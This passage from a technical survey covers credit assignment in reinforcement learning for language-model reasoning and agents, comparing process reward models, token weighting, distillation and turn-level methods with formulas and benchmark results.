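How well an implicit PRM locates mistakes is another matter. Jia and colleagues object that adding up the scores gives every step equal credit for the outcome, whichever step was responsible for it. They propose to treat a solution as only as strong as its weakest step, which means that it is wrong if any opening of it contains an error. Their method, LCA, predicts the probability $p_t$ that an error has occurred by step $t$ and combines these predictions into one for the whole solution:

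$$\hat p = \sum_t w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}.$$

Steps with a higher predicted probability of error get more weight. As $\alpha$ increases, the combined probability moves from near the maximum of the predictions towards their average. For predictions of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, it is 0.89 with $\alpha = 0.2$ and 0.65 with $\alpha = 1$. Training compares the combined probability only with whether the final answer was wrong.

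Jia and colleagues found that using the maximum turned the PRM into an ORM. The complete solution contains all the information needed to judge it, so the model learned to make a meaningful prediction only after the last step. The softer weights prevent this because every step receives some of the credit.

On ProcessBench, LCA averaged 40.2 with a 7-billion-parameter model, while the best alternative averaged 38.1. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the averages were 37.6 and 30.9. The researchers chose $\alpha$ on one of the test's four parts, so the average slightly favours LCA. When used to choose among finished answers, LCA chose correctly 55.2% of the time, one percentage point more than the next best method. The researchers did not train a policy with LCA, and they describe the use of PRMs in reinforcement learning as an open problem.

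Fan and colleagues obtained much better step judgements by letting the judge reason before deciding. In their method, TIPS, a language model reasons in writing about a solution, marks each step as valid or invalid, and then states whether the answer is correct. GRPO rewards the model only if this verdict is right, without checking the step marks. The marks still improve, because checking the steps carefully helps the model reach the right verdict.

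The argument has a precise form. Let $D$ be whether the answer is correct, $Y$ the true step labels, $Z$ the judge's written thoughts and $R$ what it has worked out before it begins to write. Then

$$I(Z;Y\mid R) \;\ge\; H(D\mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D\mid Y,R).$$

The left side is the information that the thoughts contain about the step labels. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about whether the answer is correct before the judge writes anything. The second is the binary entropy of the judge's error rate $P_e$, which falls to zero as the verdicts become perfect. The third is the uncertainty about the answer's correctness that would remain after every step label is known. The guarantee is therefore strong for mathematics, where valid steps nearly determine a correct answer. It is weaker for agents, which can fail by leaving something out, and Fan and colleagues measured smaller gains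 there.

The following results all come from 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. SCAN uses labels from continuations, as Math-Shepherd does, but tries to remove some of their noise.

| Step judge | Labels used in training | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit PRM | 197,000 outcomes | 41.5 |
| SCAN | Continuations | 61.7 |
| Instruct model, prompted only | None | 63.8 |
| Instruct model with TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 77.7 |
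| Thinking model, prompted only | None | 60.3 |
| Thinking model with TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 85.2 |

Prompting the instruct model to judge the steps worked better than training it as either kind of conventional PRM. The further gain from TIPS depends on the written thoughts, since training improved the judge's score by only 0.7 when the judge had to give its labels immediately. Two annotators examined 60 of the instruct judge's assessments and found that it had located the first error in 47 and correctly explained that error in 38 of those.

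TIPS itself uses uniform credit, so it also supports the opposing case that an outcome reward can teach skills that nothing scores directly. This doesn't always work, though. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got steadily better at the final verdict, but its step judgements peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues also didn't use the judge to train a policy. That would take a lot of compute, because the instruct judge wrote about 1,800 tokens for each solution it assessed, whereas a conventional PRM needs one pass over the text.

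### Combining step scores with an answer check

VeriGate uses a PRM only when the checker's rewards give no learning signal. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, VeriGate trains exactly as GRPO does. If every answer is wrong, it replaces GRPO's zero advantages with credit from the PRM. Such all-wrong groups are common on hard data. Before training, every answer was wrong on 45.6% of MATH prompts with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and on 82.9% of the harder prompts from DAPO's dataset.

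In such a group, VeriGate adds up the PRM's scores for a step and every step after it,

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k \ge j} r_{i,k},$$

where $r_{i,k}$ is the score of step $k$ in answer $i$. It then subtracts the average of these sums over all steps in the group and divides by their standard deviation. The result is the advantage for every token in step $j$.

Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics, with eight answers per prompt. They report average gains over GRPO of about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one. These figures match the mean of the relative improvements on six benchmarks, so small absolute changes on hard tests affect them heavily. On AIME 2024, for example, the larger model went from two correct answers to three, which counts as a 50% improvement. Average accuracy across the six benchmarks rose by 3.0 percentage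 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one.

| Training method, 1.5-billion-parameter model | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| PRM score for the whole answer, no checker | 10.0% |
| VeriGate without the gate | 21.7% |
| GRPO | 24.8% |
| VeriGate without adding later steps | 25.3% |
| Dr. GRPO | 26.6% |
| GRPO, with a PRM score for the whole answer when all fail | 26.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

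The gate matters most, since with it a single PRM score for the whole answer gains 1.9 of the 3.0 points without distinguishing between steps. Most of the benefit thus seems to come from having some signal on problems where GRPO has none. Crediting individual steps adds at most about one point, and Dr. GRPO comes within 1.2 points of VeriGate without any PRM. The differences in the table are small and come from a small model, and several of the tests are short.

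VeriGate's formula is also a flawed measure of credit because it can favor early steps over later ones that the PRM rates equally. Suppose every answer has five steps and the PRM gives each step 0.8. The sums are then 4, 3.2, 2.4, 1.6 and 0.8, and the advantages run from +1.41 for the first step to −1.41 for the last. Longer answers can also have larger sums. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages don't change if all the sums rise by the same amount, but raising every step's score by the same amount raises the early sums more than the later ones.

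Another difficulty is that the gate opens on the hardest problems, where the PRM is least reliable. On DAPO's problems, the PRM gave low scores to many correct solutions.

The *conditional reward model* (CRM), which Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Linking Process to Outcome*, ties the step scores to the outcome through probability. It predicts $h(t)$, the chance that step $t$ makes the solution wrong given that everything before it was right. The chance that the solution is still right after step $t$ is then

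$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\bigl(1-h(k)\bigr),$$

and the reward for step $t$ is $\log(1-h(t))$. If the four values of $h$ are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, the rewards are −0.11, −0.11, −2.30 and −0.69, so most of the penalty falls on the third step. They add up to the logarithm of 0.04, the predicted chance that the whole solution is right. No step can earn a positive reward, which removes the direct incentive to pad.

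CRM learns from final answers and from the position of the first error, taken from Math-Shepherd's labels. Zhang and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with four answers per prompt. The averages are again over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward during training | Average | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9% | 10.0% |
| Checker | 43.7% | 30.0% |
| PRIME, with the checker | 44.5% | 26.6% |
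| CRM | 48.5% | 43.3% |
| CRM and checker | 49.7% | 33.3% |

CRM beat the checker on all six benchmarks. It used no reference answers while training the policy, though its own training had depended on them. Taking the logarithm of an ordinary PRM's scores did not bring that PRM close to CRM, so the logarithm alone doesn't explain the result. PURE, which credits each step with the lowest score still to come, averaged 46.7% when combined with the checker.

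Chance may account for several points of these differences. The models answered each question once, and CRM solved three fewer of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 with the checker added, even though its average improved. PRIME led the checker by less than one point, far less than its developers' results suggest. PRIME scored higher than the checker on MATH-500 (81.2% against 76.2%) but lower on Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems (29.4% against 38.6%).

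Zhang and colleagues derive CRM's reward from potential-based shaping, with $\log S(t)$ as the potential, and cite the theorem by Ng and colleagues that such rewards leave the best policy unchanged. But without discounting, the theorem requires the potential to be zero at the end of the task. CRM keeps the final value, so its rewards for a solution add up to $\log S(T)$, the model's prediction of success after the last step $T$. This lets CRM train a policy without a checker, but it also means a wrong prediction can change which policy is best.

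## Token-level signals from the model's own probabilities or from a teacher

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and several methods use these probabilities to assign credit without training a critic or a process reward model. Some use them to decide how strongly the outcome reward acts on each token. Others compare them with a teacher's probabilities, which adds information that the outcome reward doesn't contain.

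### Training only on uncertain tokens

*Entropy* measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. If $p_{t,j}$ is the probability of the $j$-th possible token at position $t$, the entropy there is

$$H_t = -\sum_j p_{t,j} \log p_{t,j}.$$

The entropy of a model's next-token distribution, measured in nats, is 0 when the model is certain and 0.69 when it is evenly split between two tokens. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured this entropy for more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving AIME problems. It was below 0.01 for about half of the tokens and above 0.672 for only 20%. The most uncertain tokens were often words such as "however", "suppose" and "since", which set the direction of the reasoning that follows. The most certain tokens completed words or mathematical expressions.

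The researchers then trained three base models with DAPO, computing the gradient from only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. These *forking tokens* kept the usual outcome advantage. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts per question.

| Base model | Accuracy, all tokens | Accuracy, top 20% | Response length, all tokens | Response length, top 20% |
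|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | 4,022 | 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | 4,752 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | 5,849 | 7,227 |

The largest gain was 11 points, on AIME 2025 with the 32-billion-parameter model. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on only the other 80% of tokens worked much worse than training it on all tokens. Wang and colleagues suggest that the forking tokens help the model explore. Responses also became 24% to 61% longer, so some of the improvement may come from longer reasoning. The method also did better with Llama-3.1-8B, but both versions scored so low on AIME that the researchers consider this result less convincing.

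A two-token choice shows why uncertain tokens matter so much. Suppose the model picks the first token with probability $p$, and the chances of success after the two tokens are $Q_1$ and $Q_2$. As in the earlier two-word example, let $\theta$ be the difference between their raw scores. The average update to $\theta$ is then

$$p(1-p)(Q_1 - Q_2).$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.0099 when $p$ is 0.99. If the choice matters equally in both cases, the average update is about 25 times larger at the uncertain token. Ordinary training therefore already changes forking tokens most. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found this pattern in a small check of 2,048 token positions, where the 10% with the highest entropy accounted for 70.3% of the change made by reinforcement learning.

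Entropy is related only to the first factor. The second, $Q_1 - Q_2$, is the effect of the choice on the outcome, and a model can be very uncertain between two tokens that lead to the same result. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of "company" and "company's", which an entropy rule can mistake for a fork. It proposes finding forks by substituting tokens and sampling continuations, which again requires the compute for resampling. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most tokens used for planning had high entropy, but that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were used for planning.

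A strict cut-off also ignores confident mistakes. If the model gives a wrong digit a probability of 0.99, that position has low entropy and its token receives no direct correction. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) therefore keeps low-entropy tokens in training, under different constraints. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) replaces the cut-off with graded weights, because entropy limits how much credit a token can carry on average but doesn't determine how much it should receive. Tokens chosen at uncertain positions often had low probabilities, and *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) warns that overemphasising such tokens can make training unstable.

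### Measuring a token's effect on the answer

In *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) try to measure directly how much each token affects the final answer. Their method, OAR, has two versions. OAR-P replaces one token at a time with a meaningless filler token and measures how far the model's probabilities for the final answer shift. A large shift means the answer depended on that token. OAR-G approximates this for all tokens at once by adding a little noise to their internal representations and computing how sensitive the answer is to each token.

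OAR scales the resulting importance scores to between 0 and 1 and turns them into weights, which are below 1 for tokens scoring under a threshold and above 1 for tokens scoring over it. With a threshold of 0.4 and the paper's boosting strength, three tokens with scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 1 get weights of 0.5, 1 and 3. OAR then divides the weights by their average, giving 0.33, 0.67 and 2, so that they sum to the number of tokens. Each token's advantage is its weight times the rollout's ordinary GRPO advantage. OAR therefore redistributes the outcome reward among tokens without changing the total credit.

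The following averages are for Qwen2.5-7B on five mathematics benchmarks. They mix single-attempt accuracy with the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts.

| Token weights | Average |
|---|---|
| Uniform (GRPO) | 51.3% |
| Random | 51.1% |
| Bonus for high entropy | 52.5% |
| OAR-G | 53.2% |
| OAR-P | 53.7% |

The entropy bonus achieved half of OAR-P's gain over GRPO. To check the importance scores, the researchers replaced individual tokens in 500 correct solutions with the model's second choice and let the model finish each solution from there. Both versions of OAR were better than entropy at identifying the tokens whose replacement made the answer wrong.

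For responses of at most 1,024 tokens, training updates took 4.2 times as long per token with OAR-P and 1.4 times as long with OAR-G. The results also depend on the threshold. On MATH-500, OAR-G scored 78.1% with a threshold of 0.3 but 74.2% with 0.7, below GRPO's 75.8%.

A more basic limit is that the scores measure how much a token influenced the answer, not whether it helped. In the failed four-step solution, the good first step and the mistaken third step could both strongly influence the answer, and OAR would then penalise both more heavily. Only averaging over many rollouts can show that the first step was useful.

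### Rewarding progress towards the known answer

*Marginal Information Gain* (MIG) uses the correct answer to give progress a direction. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, insert the reference answer $y^*$ after each reasoning step and compute how probable the model finds it. After step $k$, the score is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens,

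$$\ell_k = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, s_{1:k}, y^*_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the problem and $s_{1:k}$ are the steps so far. A step earns a reward only if it raises this score above its previous maximum:

$$g_k = \max\Bigl(0,\ \ell_k - \max_{j<k} \ell_j\Bigr).$$

Suppose the answer is one token long and its probability is 0.1 before the first step, then 0.2, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.4 after each of the four steps. The rewards are 0.69, 0, 0 and 0.69. The third step gets no reward because it only recovers what the second step lost, so the model cannot gain by repeatedly lowering and restoring the probability.

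These rewards sum to the highest score reached minus the starting score. A solution that gets close to the answer and then goes wrong keeps all the reward it earned, so MIG adds a new reward instead of redistributing the outcome. An invalid step can also earn credit if it makes the answer more probable. The researchers therefore combine MIG with an ordinary answer check. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model and averaged its accuracy over four text benchmarks.

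| Training signal | Average |
|---|---|
| Answer check | 63.9% |
| Probability of the answer after the full reasoning | 60.5% |
| MIG alone | 63.0% |
| MIG and answer check, with MIG credit divided between steps | 64.4% |
| MIG and answer check | 64.9% |
| The same, plus imitation of correct solutions | 65.1% |

The standard version measures progress at every step but gives all reasoning tokens in a rollout the same MIG advantage, based on the sum of the rewards. Dividing the credit between steps gave a slightly lower score. The gain therefore seems to come from ranking whole rollouts more finely than right or wrong, not from locating the useful steps. Each result comes from a single run, so differences this small may be due to chance. The extra scoring added only 7% to training time in a test with the 3-billion-parameter model, because it processes the short reference answer and doesn't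 generate new text. *IG-Search* (2026) uses a similar measure to reward search agents for finding useful documents.

### Learning from a stronger model

*Distillation* trains a student model to imitate a teacher. In the usual form, the student learns from text that the teacher wrote, so it gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the rollout and the teacher scores each token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 report from the AI company, uses the advantage

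$$\hat A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the student's token and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. If the student gave the token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.3. If they agree, it is zero. Averaged over the student's choices, this is minus the *reverse KL divergence*, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Each token's credit ignores all later tokens, so training can even use unfinished rollouts.

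In one example, the student treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic and ignored the melting. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the misleading phrases, but not the wrong final answer, because it followed predictably from the text before it.

Thinking Machines Lab started with an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on 400,000 prompts with solutions written by another model. The lab then compared the additional computation, in floating-point operations (FLOPs), needed to raise the model's AIME 2024 score from 60% to about 70%.

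| Method | AIME 2024 | Teacher FLOPs | Student FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| More teacher-written solutions | about 70% (extrapolated) | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation | 70% | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

On-policy distillation needed about 9 times less computation than the extrapolated run if the teacher's solutions already existed, and about 30 times less if the teacher still had to generate them. The company estimated that reinforcement learning would need about as much computation as the extrapolated run, but did not measure it. Qwen3's developers compared the two methods more directly. Reinforcement learning reached 67.6% after 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% after 1,800.

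In another experiment, the company trained a base model with reinforcement learning, then used the trained model to teach the original base model. The student matched its teacher in under 10 updates, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. Shorter rollouts and smaller batches brought the total reduction in compute to a factor of 50 to 100. This shows how quickly a model can learn an existing policy, but the compute figure excludes the reinforcement learning that produced that policy.

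### How the teacher limits the student

OAR and entropy weighting change only the size of a token's credit, so a correct rollout with a positive advantage cannot end up with a negative total. Under distillation, a correct rollout's total can be negative. If the student finds a better method than its teacher's and gives that method's first token a probability of 0.6, while the teacher gives it 0.2, the token's advantage is log(0.2/0.6) ≈ −1.1 whether or not the answer is right. The average reward is highest when the student matches the teacher exactly, so the signal does not push the student to improve further.

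Thinking Machines Lab calls the reward "unhackable" in the sense that a student with low divergence from the teacher must behave in ways that the teacher assigns high probability to. This does not protect the student from faults in the teacher. *Compatibility Matters* (2026) lists confidently wrong teachers and teachers trained towards an undesirable reward among the ways distillation can fail.

The gains from distillation also depend on the student's own ability. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) found that distillation raised small models' accuracy on a single attempt, but never above what they could already reach in many attempts. The gain came from problems the student could already sometimes solve.

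The strongest teacher isn't always the best one. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested several teachers on a 1.7-billion-parameter student, and the most capable one failed. A teacher's success depended on whether its token scores distinguished the student's correct rollouts from its incorrect ones. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds that the student may write text so unlike the teacher's own that the teacher can no longer correct it reliably.

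Developers can combine the teacher's scores with an outcome reward, so that training can improve the student beyond its teacher's level. LMSYS (2026) describes how Miles, a training framework, supports this. Distillation may not need fresh rollouts throughout training. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) found that rollouts sampled once from the initial student often worked better than fresh ones.

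### A model as its own teacher

A model can also act as its own teacher if it sees more information in that role. In SDPO, which Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced, the model first attempts a problem. It then receives feedback $f$, such as an error message or a successful attempt from the same group, and recomputes the probabilities of its original tokens without writing a new answer. The advantage is

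$$\hat A_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

A token gets a negative advantage if the feedback makes it less likely. In one example, the model wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the feedback was that the range should exclude *n*. This changed the token probabilities mostly in the part of the code that set the end of the range. The full method compares probabilities for about 100 candidate tokens at each position, not just the one the model chose.

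On 131 recent programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy with Qwen3-8B, compared with 41.2% for a GRPO baseline that included several later fixes to GRPO. SDPO matched the baseline's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated attempts. Unlike GRPO, it can also use error messages to learn from a group in which every attempt fails.

These gains come partly from the feedback and partly from assigning credit to individual tokens. When the researchers averaged the token advantages so that each attempt had a single value, SDPO still beat GRPO, but by a smaller margin. They also varied the teacher's input.

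| Feedback shown to the teacher | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Program output | 39.9% |
| A successful attempt | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the student's original attempt | 44.5% |

The teacher improves during training because it shares the student's parameters, and the student eventually surpassed the initial teacher. But training eventually diverged when the teacher always used the newest parameters, so the teacher had to change more slowly. SDPO also depends on the model's ability to use feedback. It gained little over GRPO with small Qwen3 models and did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

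A self-teacher uses the answer to decide which tokens to reinforce, whereas the privileged critic uses it only to set a baseline. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that self-teaching biases the update relative to the outcome reward. *VISTA* (2026) shows that a teacher given a reference solution may favour a shortcut that makes sense only to someone who has read that solution, or give a low probability to a sound step because the solution uses a different approach.

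Knowing the answer can also change how the model reasons. SDPO's responses were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's, which the researchers attribute to less repetition and circular reasoning. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) gives a less favourable explanation, that a model expresses little doubt when it has seen the solution. In the paper's training data, correct responses averaged about 2,000 tokens when the model had seen the solution and about 12,000 when it had not. A student that imitates the shorter responses may stop expressing doubt even though it still needs to notice and correct its own errors. In this experiment, the student learned from finished responses rather than from SDPO's token scores, so the result does not show that SDPO causes the same harm.

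## Credit for individual turns in multi-step agents

In each turn, an agent writes a response, such as a search query or a command, and the environment returns output. There may be dozens of turns before a checker scores the outcome. The turn is a natural unit for credit because the environment reacts only to complete responses. A developer must decide how much credit to give each turn for the outcome and how to divide that credit among the turn's tokens.

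### What changes over many turns

The environment's replies can vary between runs, so any measurement of an agent's progress is partly luck. Suppose an agent has a 0.5 chance of success before it runs a search. Half the time the search engine returns a useful page and the chance rises to 0.7. Otherwise it falls to 0.3. The measured change is +0.2 or −0.2, even though the decision to search had an advantage of zero. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much, Then Where* that the change in value equals the action's advantage only when the action fully determines the environment's reply. With random replies, the two are equal only on average.

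Much of the environment is also hidden from the agent. An agent looking for a cup doesn't know which cupboard holds it, so opening an empty cupboard can be a sensible turn that seems to achieve nothing. Two situations can look identical to the agent but differ in ways it can't see, so outcomes alone may not show which action was right. Hidden information also makes it hard to check a turn in advance. Zhang gives the example of a search query, whose usefulness depends on results nobody has seen yet.

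Long attempts also contain more good work that ends in failure. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) followed each agent up to the first search result that contained the answer, and found that 38% to 51% of the search tokens up to that point belonged to rollouts that later gave a wrong answer. GRPO penalises these searches along with the wrong answer. If agents that found the evidence answer no better than agents that didn't, successful searches receive no net credit. That is accurate for the current model, but it doesn't reinforce finding evidence that the model could later learn to use.

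GRPO learns by comparing attempts at the same task, so a group in which every attempt fails provides no learning signal. *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened in 9 of 16 groups at the start of training on ALFWorld, and in 14 of 16 on WebShop. Most research on turn-level credit uses these two simulated environments. In ALFWorld, an agent carries out household tasks through text commands, such as heating a cup and putting it in a cabinet. In WebShop, it has to find and buy a product that matches a description.

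### Comparing turns that start from the same state

Agents in such environments often return to a state they have already visited or reach one that another attempt also reached. Feng and colleagues introduced GiGPO (Group-in-Group Policy Optimization) in 2025 to use these repeated states. Within a group of rollouts, it collects all the turns that started from the same state and compares the rewards that followed each turn, giving less weight to later rewards.

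Suppose three agents each stand at a closed microwave with a cold cup to heat. Agent A opens the microwave and finishes the task four turns later. Agent B walks away, comes back after ten turns, opens the microwave and also finishes four turns later. Agent C walks away and fails. With a discount of 0.95 per turn, a success four turns later is worth 0.95⁴ = 0.81. The average over the four turns taken at the closed microwave (one by A, two by B and one by C) is 0.53. The table leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

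| Turn at the microwave | Discounted reward | GiGPO's turn advantage | GRPO's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A opens it | 0.81 | +0.29 | +0.33 |
| B walks away | 0.49 | −0.04 | +0.33 |
| B returns and opens it | 0.81 | +0.29 | +0.33 |
| C walks away | 0 | −0.53 | −0.67 |

GiGPO adds its turn advantage to GRPO's advantage. With equal weights, B's detour receives +0.29, and its later, useful decision to open the microwave receives +0.62. GiGPO learns only from outcomes and needs no critic or extra rollouts. Its turn advantages need not sum to the same constant in each rollout, so it does not strictly redistribute the outcome reward. The discount also adds a preference for fast solutions.

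In the GiGPO paper's experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, GiGPO had success rates of 86.1% on ALFWorld and 67.4% on WebShop, compared with 72.8% and 56.8% for GRPO. With the 7-billion-parameter version, the success rates were 90.2% and 75.2% for GiGPO, and 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO.

The turn advantage disappears when no state repeats, and it is zero when every attempt fails. Later methods try to get more from the same rollouts. HGPO builds a hierarchy of groups instead of a single level. GraphGPO joins the rollouts into one map of states. *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes it as crediting a turn for how much closer it brings the agent to a successful state on that map. GraphGPO can therefore credit a turn in a failed attempt, but only if another attempt succeeded.

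### Value models that work turn by turn

A critic can estimate the value of a state that no other rollout reached. ArCHer (Zhou et al., 2024) trains a critic to estimate the value of whole utterances and uses those estimates to guide learning at the token level. Turn-PPO (Li et al., 2025) applies this idea to PPO. Its critic makes one prediction per turn, GAE calculates one advantage per turn, and PPO clips the change in probability of the complete response instead of each token.

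Treating each turn as a single step, instead of each token, leaves fewer steps between an early decision and the final reward. Suppose a task has 20 more turns of 100 tokens each. With λ at 0.95 and no discount, the final reward has a weight of about 36% when carried back over 20 turns, but effectively none when carried back over 2,000 tokens. The critic also doesn't have to predict success from a half-written command.

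*VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared turn-level and token-level critics on two further tests. The first was Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, here with images and a 3-billion-parameter model. The second was ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science tasks, with a 7-billion-parameter model. The Sokoban results are for training with sparse rewards.

| Method | Unit of credit | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
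|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Whole rollout | 28.7% | 38.1% |
| GiGPO | Rollout, plus turns from repeated states | 63.8% | 40.2% |
| PPO, with GAE across turns | Token | 35.4% | 40.6% |
| Turn-PPO | Turn | 78.1% | 50.7% |

Turn-PPO was clearly better here, but the best unit for assigning credit depends on the task. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Turn-PPO beat token-level PPO on ALFWorld but did slightly worse on WebShop. GiGPO's results were also uneven. When Sokoban gave rewards during the puzzle as well as at the end, GiGPO scored 47.7%, below GRPO's 60.9%.

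### Progress towards a known answer

Developers usually know the correct answer to each question used to train a search agent, so they can also measure progress by how much each search raises the probability the model assigns to that answer. A search that finds useful documents should raise it. Marginal Information Gain, described earlier, applies this idea to reasoning steps. But an agent could also raise the probability by mentioning likely answers in its own reasoning, without finding anything.

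Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, remove this possibility by scoring the documents alone. Their method, ECA, gives a frozen copy of the current model the question and the documents found so far, without the agent's reasoning or queries. The score Φ is the average log-probability of the reference answer's tokens. If D₀ is the empty set of documents, Dₖ the set after search k and H the maximum number of searches, the better of ECA's two versions credits search k in proportion to

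$$\Phi(D_H) - \Phi(D_{k-1}).$$

The credit for a search includes progress made by later searches, because an early search may find a name that a later one needs. If Φ starts at −8 and is −4, −7 and −7 after three searches, the first search receives credit for the overall gain of 1. ECA's other version limits each change in Φ to between −2 and 2 before adding them, so the gain of 4 counts as 2, the loss of 3 counts as a loss of 2, and the first search receives no credit. Neither version gives positive credit to a search that returns only documents the agent has already seen, since it could otherwise receive credit for the progress of later searches.

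ECA then measures each rollout's credit against the average and spread of the other half of its group, so that a rare discovery does not raise its own baseline. It multiplies the result by 0.1 and adds it to GRPO's advantage for the search query and the reasoning that led to the query. The tokens of the final answer receive only the outcome advantage.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on 8,192 questions, allowing at most three searches per question, and tested them on seven sets of questions. The figures are the average share of answers that exactly matched a reference answer.

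| Method | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.19% | 37.82% |
| RLOO | 35.43% | 40.56% |
| GiGPO | 36.96% | 41.09% |
| ECA | 38.22% | 42.62% |

ECA beats GRPO by 1.03 and 4.80 percentage points, and GiGPO by 1.26 and 1.53 points. The 4.80-point gain partly reflects a weak baseline. GRPO barely improved with the larger model, and RLOO, which also gives every token the same credit, beat GRPO by 2.74 points.

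ECA produced a signal in 97.8% of the groups in which every attempt failed, but a signal alone did not improve accuracy. When the researchers gave the extra credit only to the query's tokens, 98.0% of these groups still had a signal, yet the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to 35.27%, below GRPO's. They attribute the drop to leaving out the reasoning before the query, where the model decides what to look for. ECA also affected how often agents repeated searches. With the smaller model, GRPO raised the share of attempts with a repeated query from 24% before training to 42%, while ECA kept it at 25%.

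The credit is a new reward and can be wrong. A document that names an essential intermediate person or place may not make the final answer more likely, and a failed attempt keeps the credit for the documents it found. ECA's small weight limits the damage. *TRACE* (2026), which also rewards gains in the answer's likelihood, found that too large a weight let this signal overwhelm the reward for a correct final answer. With a suitable weight, it raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult web research, from 30.0 with GRPO to 34.6. Rewarding the plain change in log-probability gave 32.4, and the rest of the gain came from dividing that change by the distance still to go. *CIGPO* (2026) keeps the scoring model fixed during training so that the reward does not drift, whereas ECA updates its scorer with the policy.

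### Checking or judging each action

Some tasks allow an objective check of every action. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) uses an *oracle*, a program that can already solve the task. At each turn, the oracle works out which actions are best from the current state, and the agent's action counts as correct if it is one of them. In a maze, for example, a shortest-path algorithm could list every move that brings the agent closer to the exit. The check needs no continuations and also works in failed attempts.

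It also requires a solver that can start from any state the agent reaches, which rules out most open-ended work. Developers can instead check simpler properties, such as whether recorded evidence supports a claim, but these are less informative about the outcome. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) notes that passing a local check proves only the property it tests, not that the final answer is correct.

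Where no such check exists, developers can ask another model to judge each turn. Fan, Zheng and colleagues used Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. Their method, DM-PRM, gives Jev the task and a log of the attempt and asks whether each turn made progress, so nobody has to label steps or train a critic. It then subtracts the average score for all turns in the group from each turn's score, divides by the standard deviation and adds the result to the advantage from an existing method.

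In one ALFWorld group, all eight attempts failed, but the scores were still high for steps where the agent reached or opened the fridge or microwave, or took the potato. Scores were close to zero for commands that did nothing. The table shows success rates for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, before and after adding DM-PRM to each method.

| Method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
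|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% → 90.0% | 63.7% → 92.9% | 59.1% → 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% → 91.3% | 86.6% → 93.5% | 66.1% → 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% → 94.0% | 88.3% → 93.6% | 73.8% → 75.9% |

The gains are much smaller when the base method already assigns credit to individual turns. Scoring took less than 2% of the training time and cost under $20 per run. On ALFWorld, training finished sooner than with GRPO because the agents solved tasks in fewer turns.

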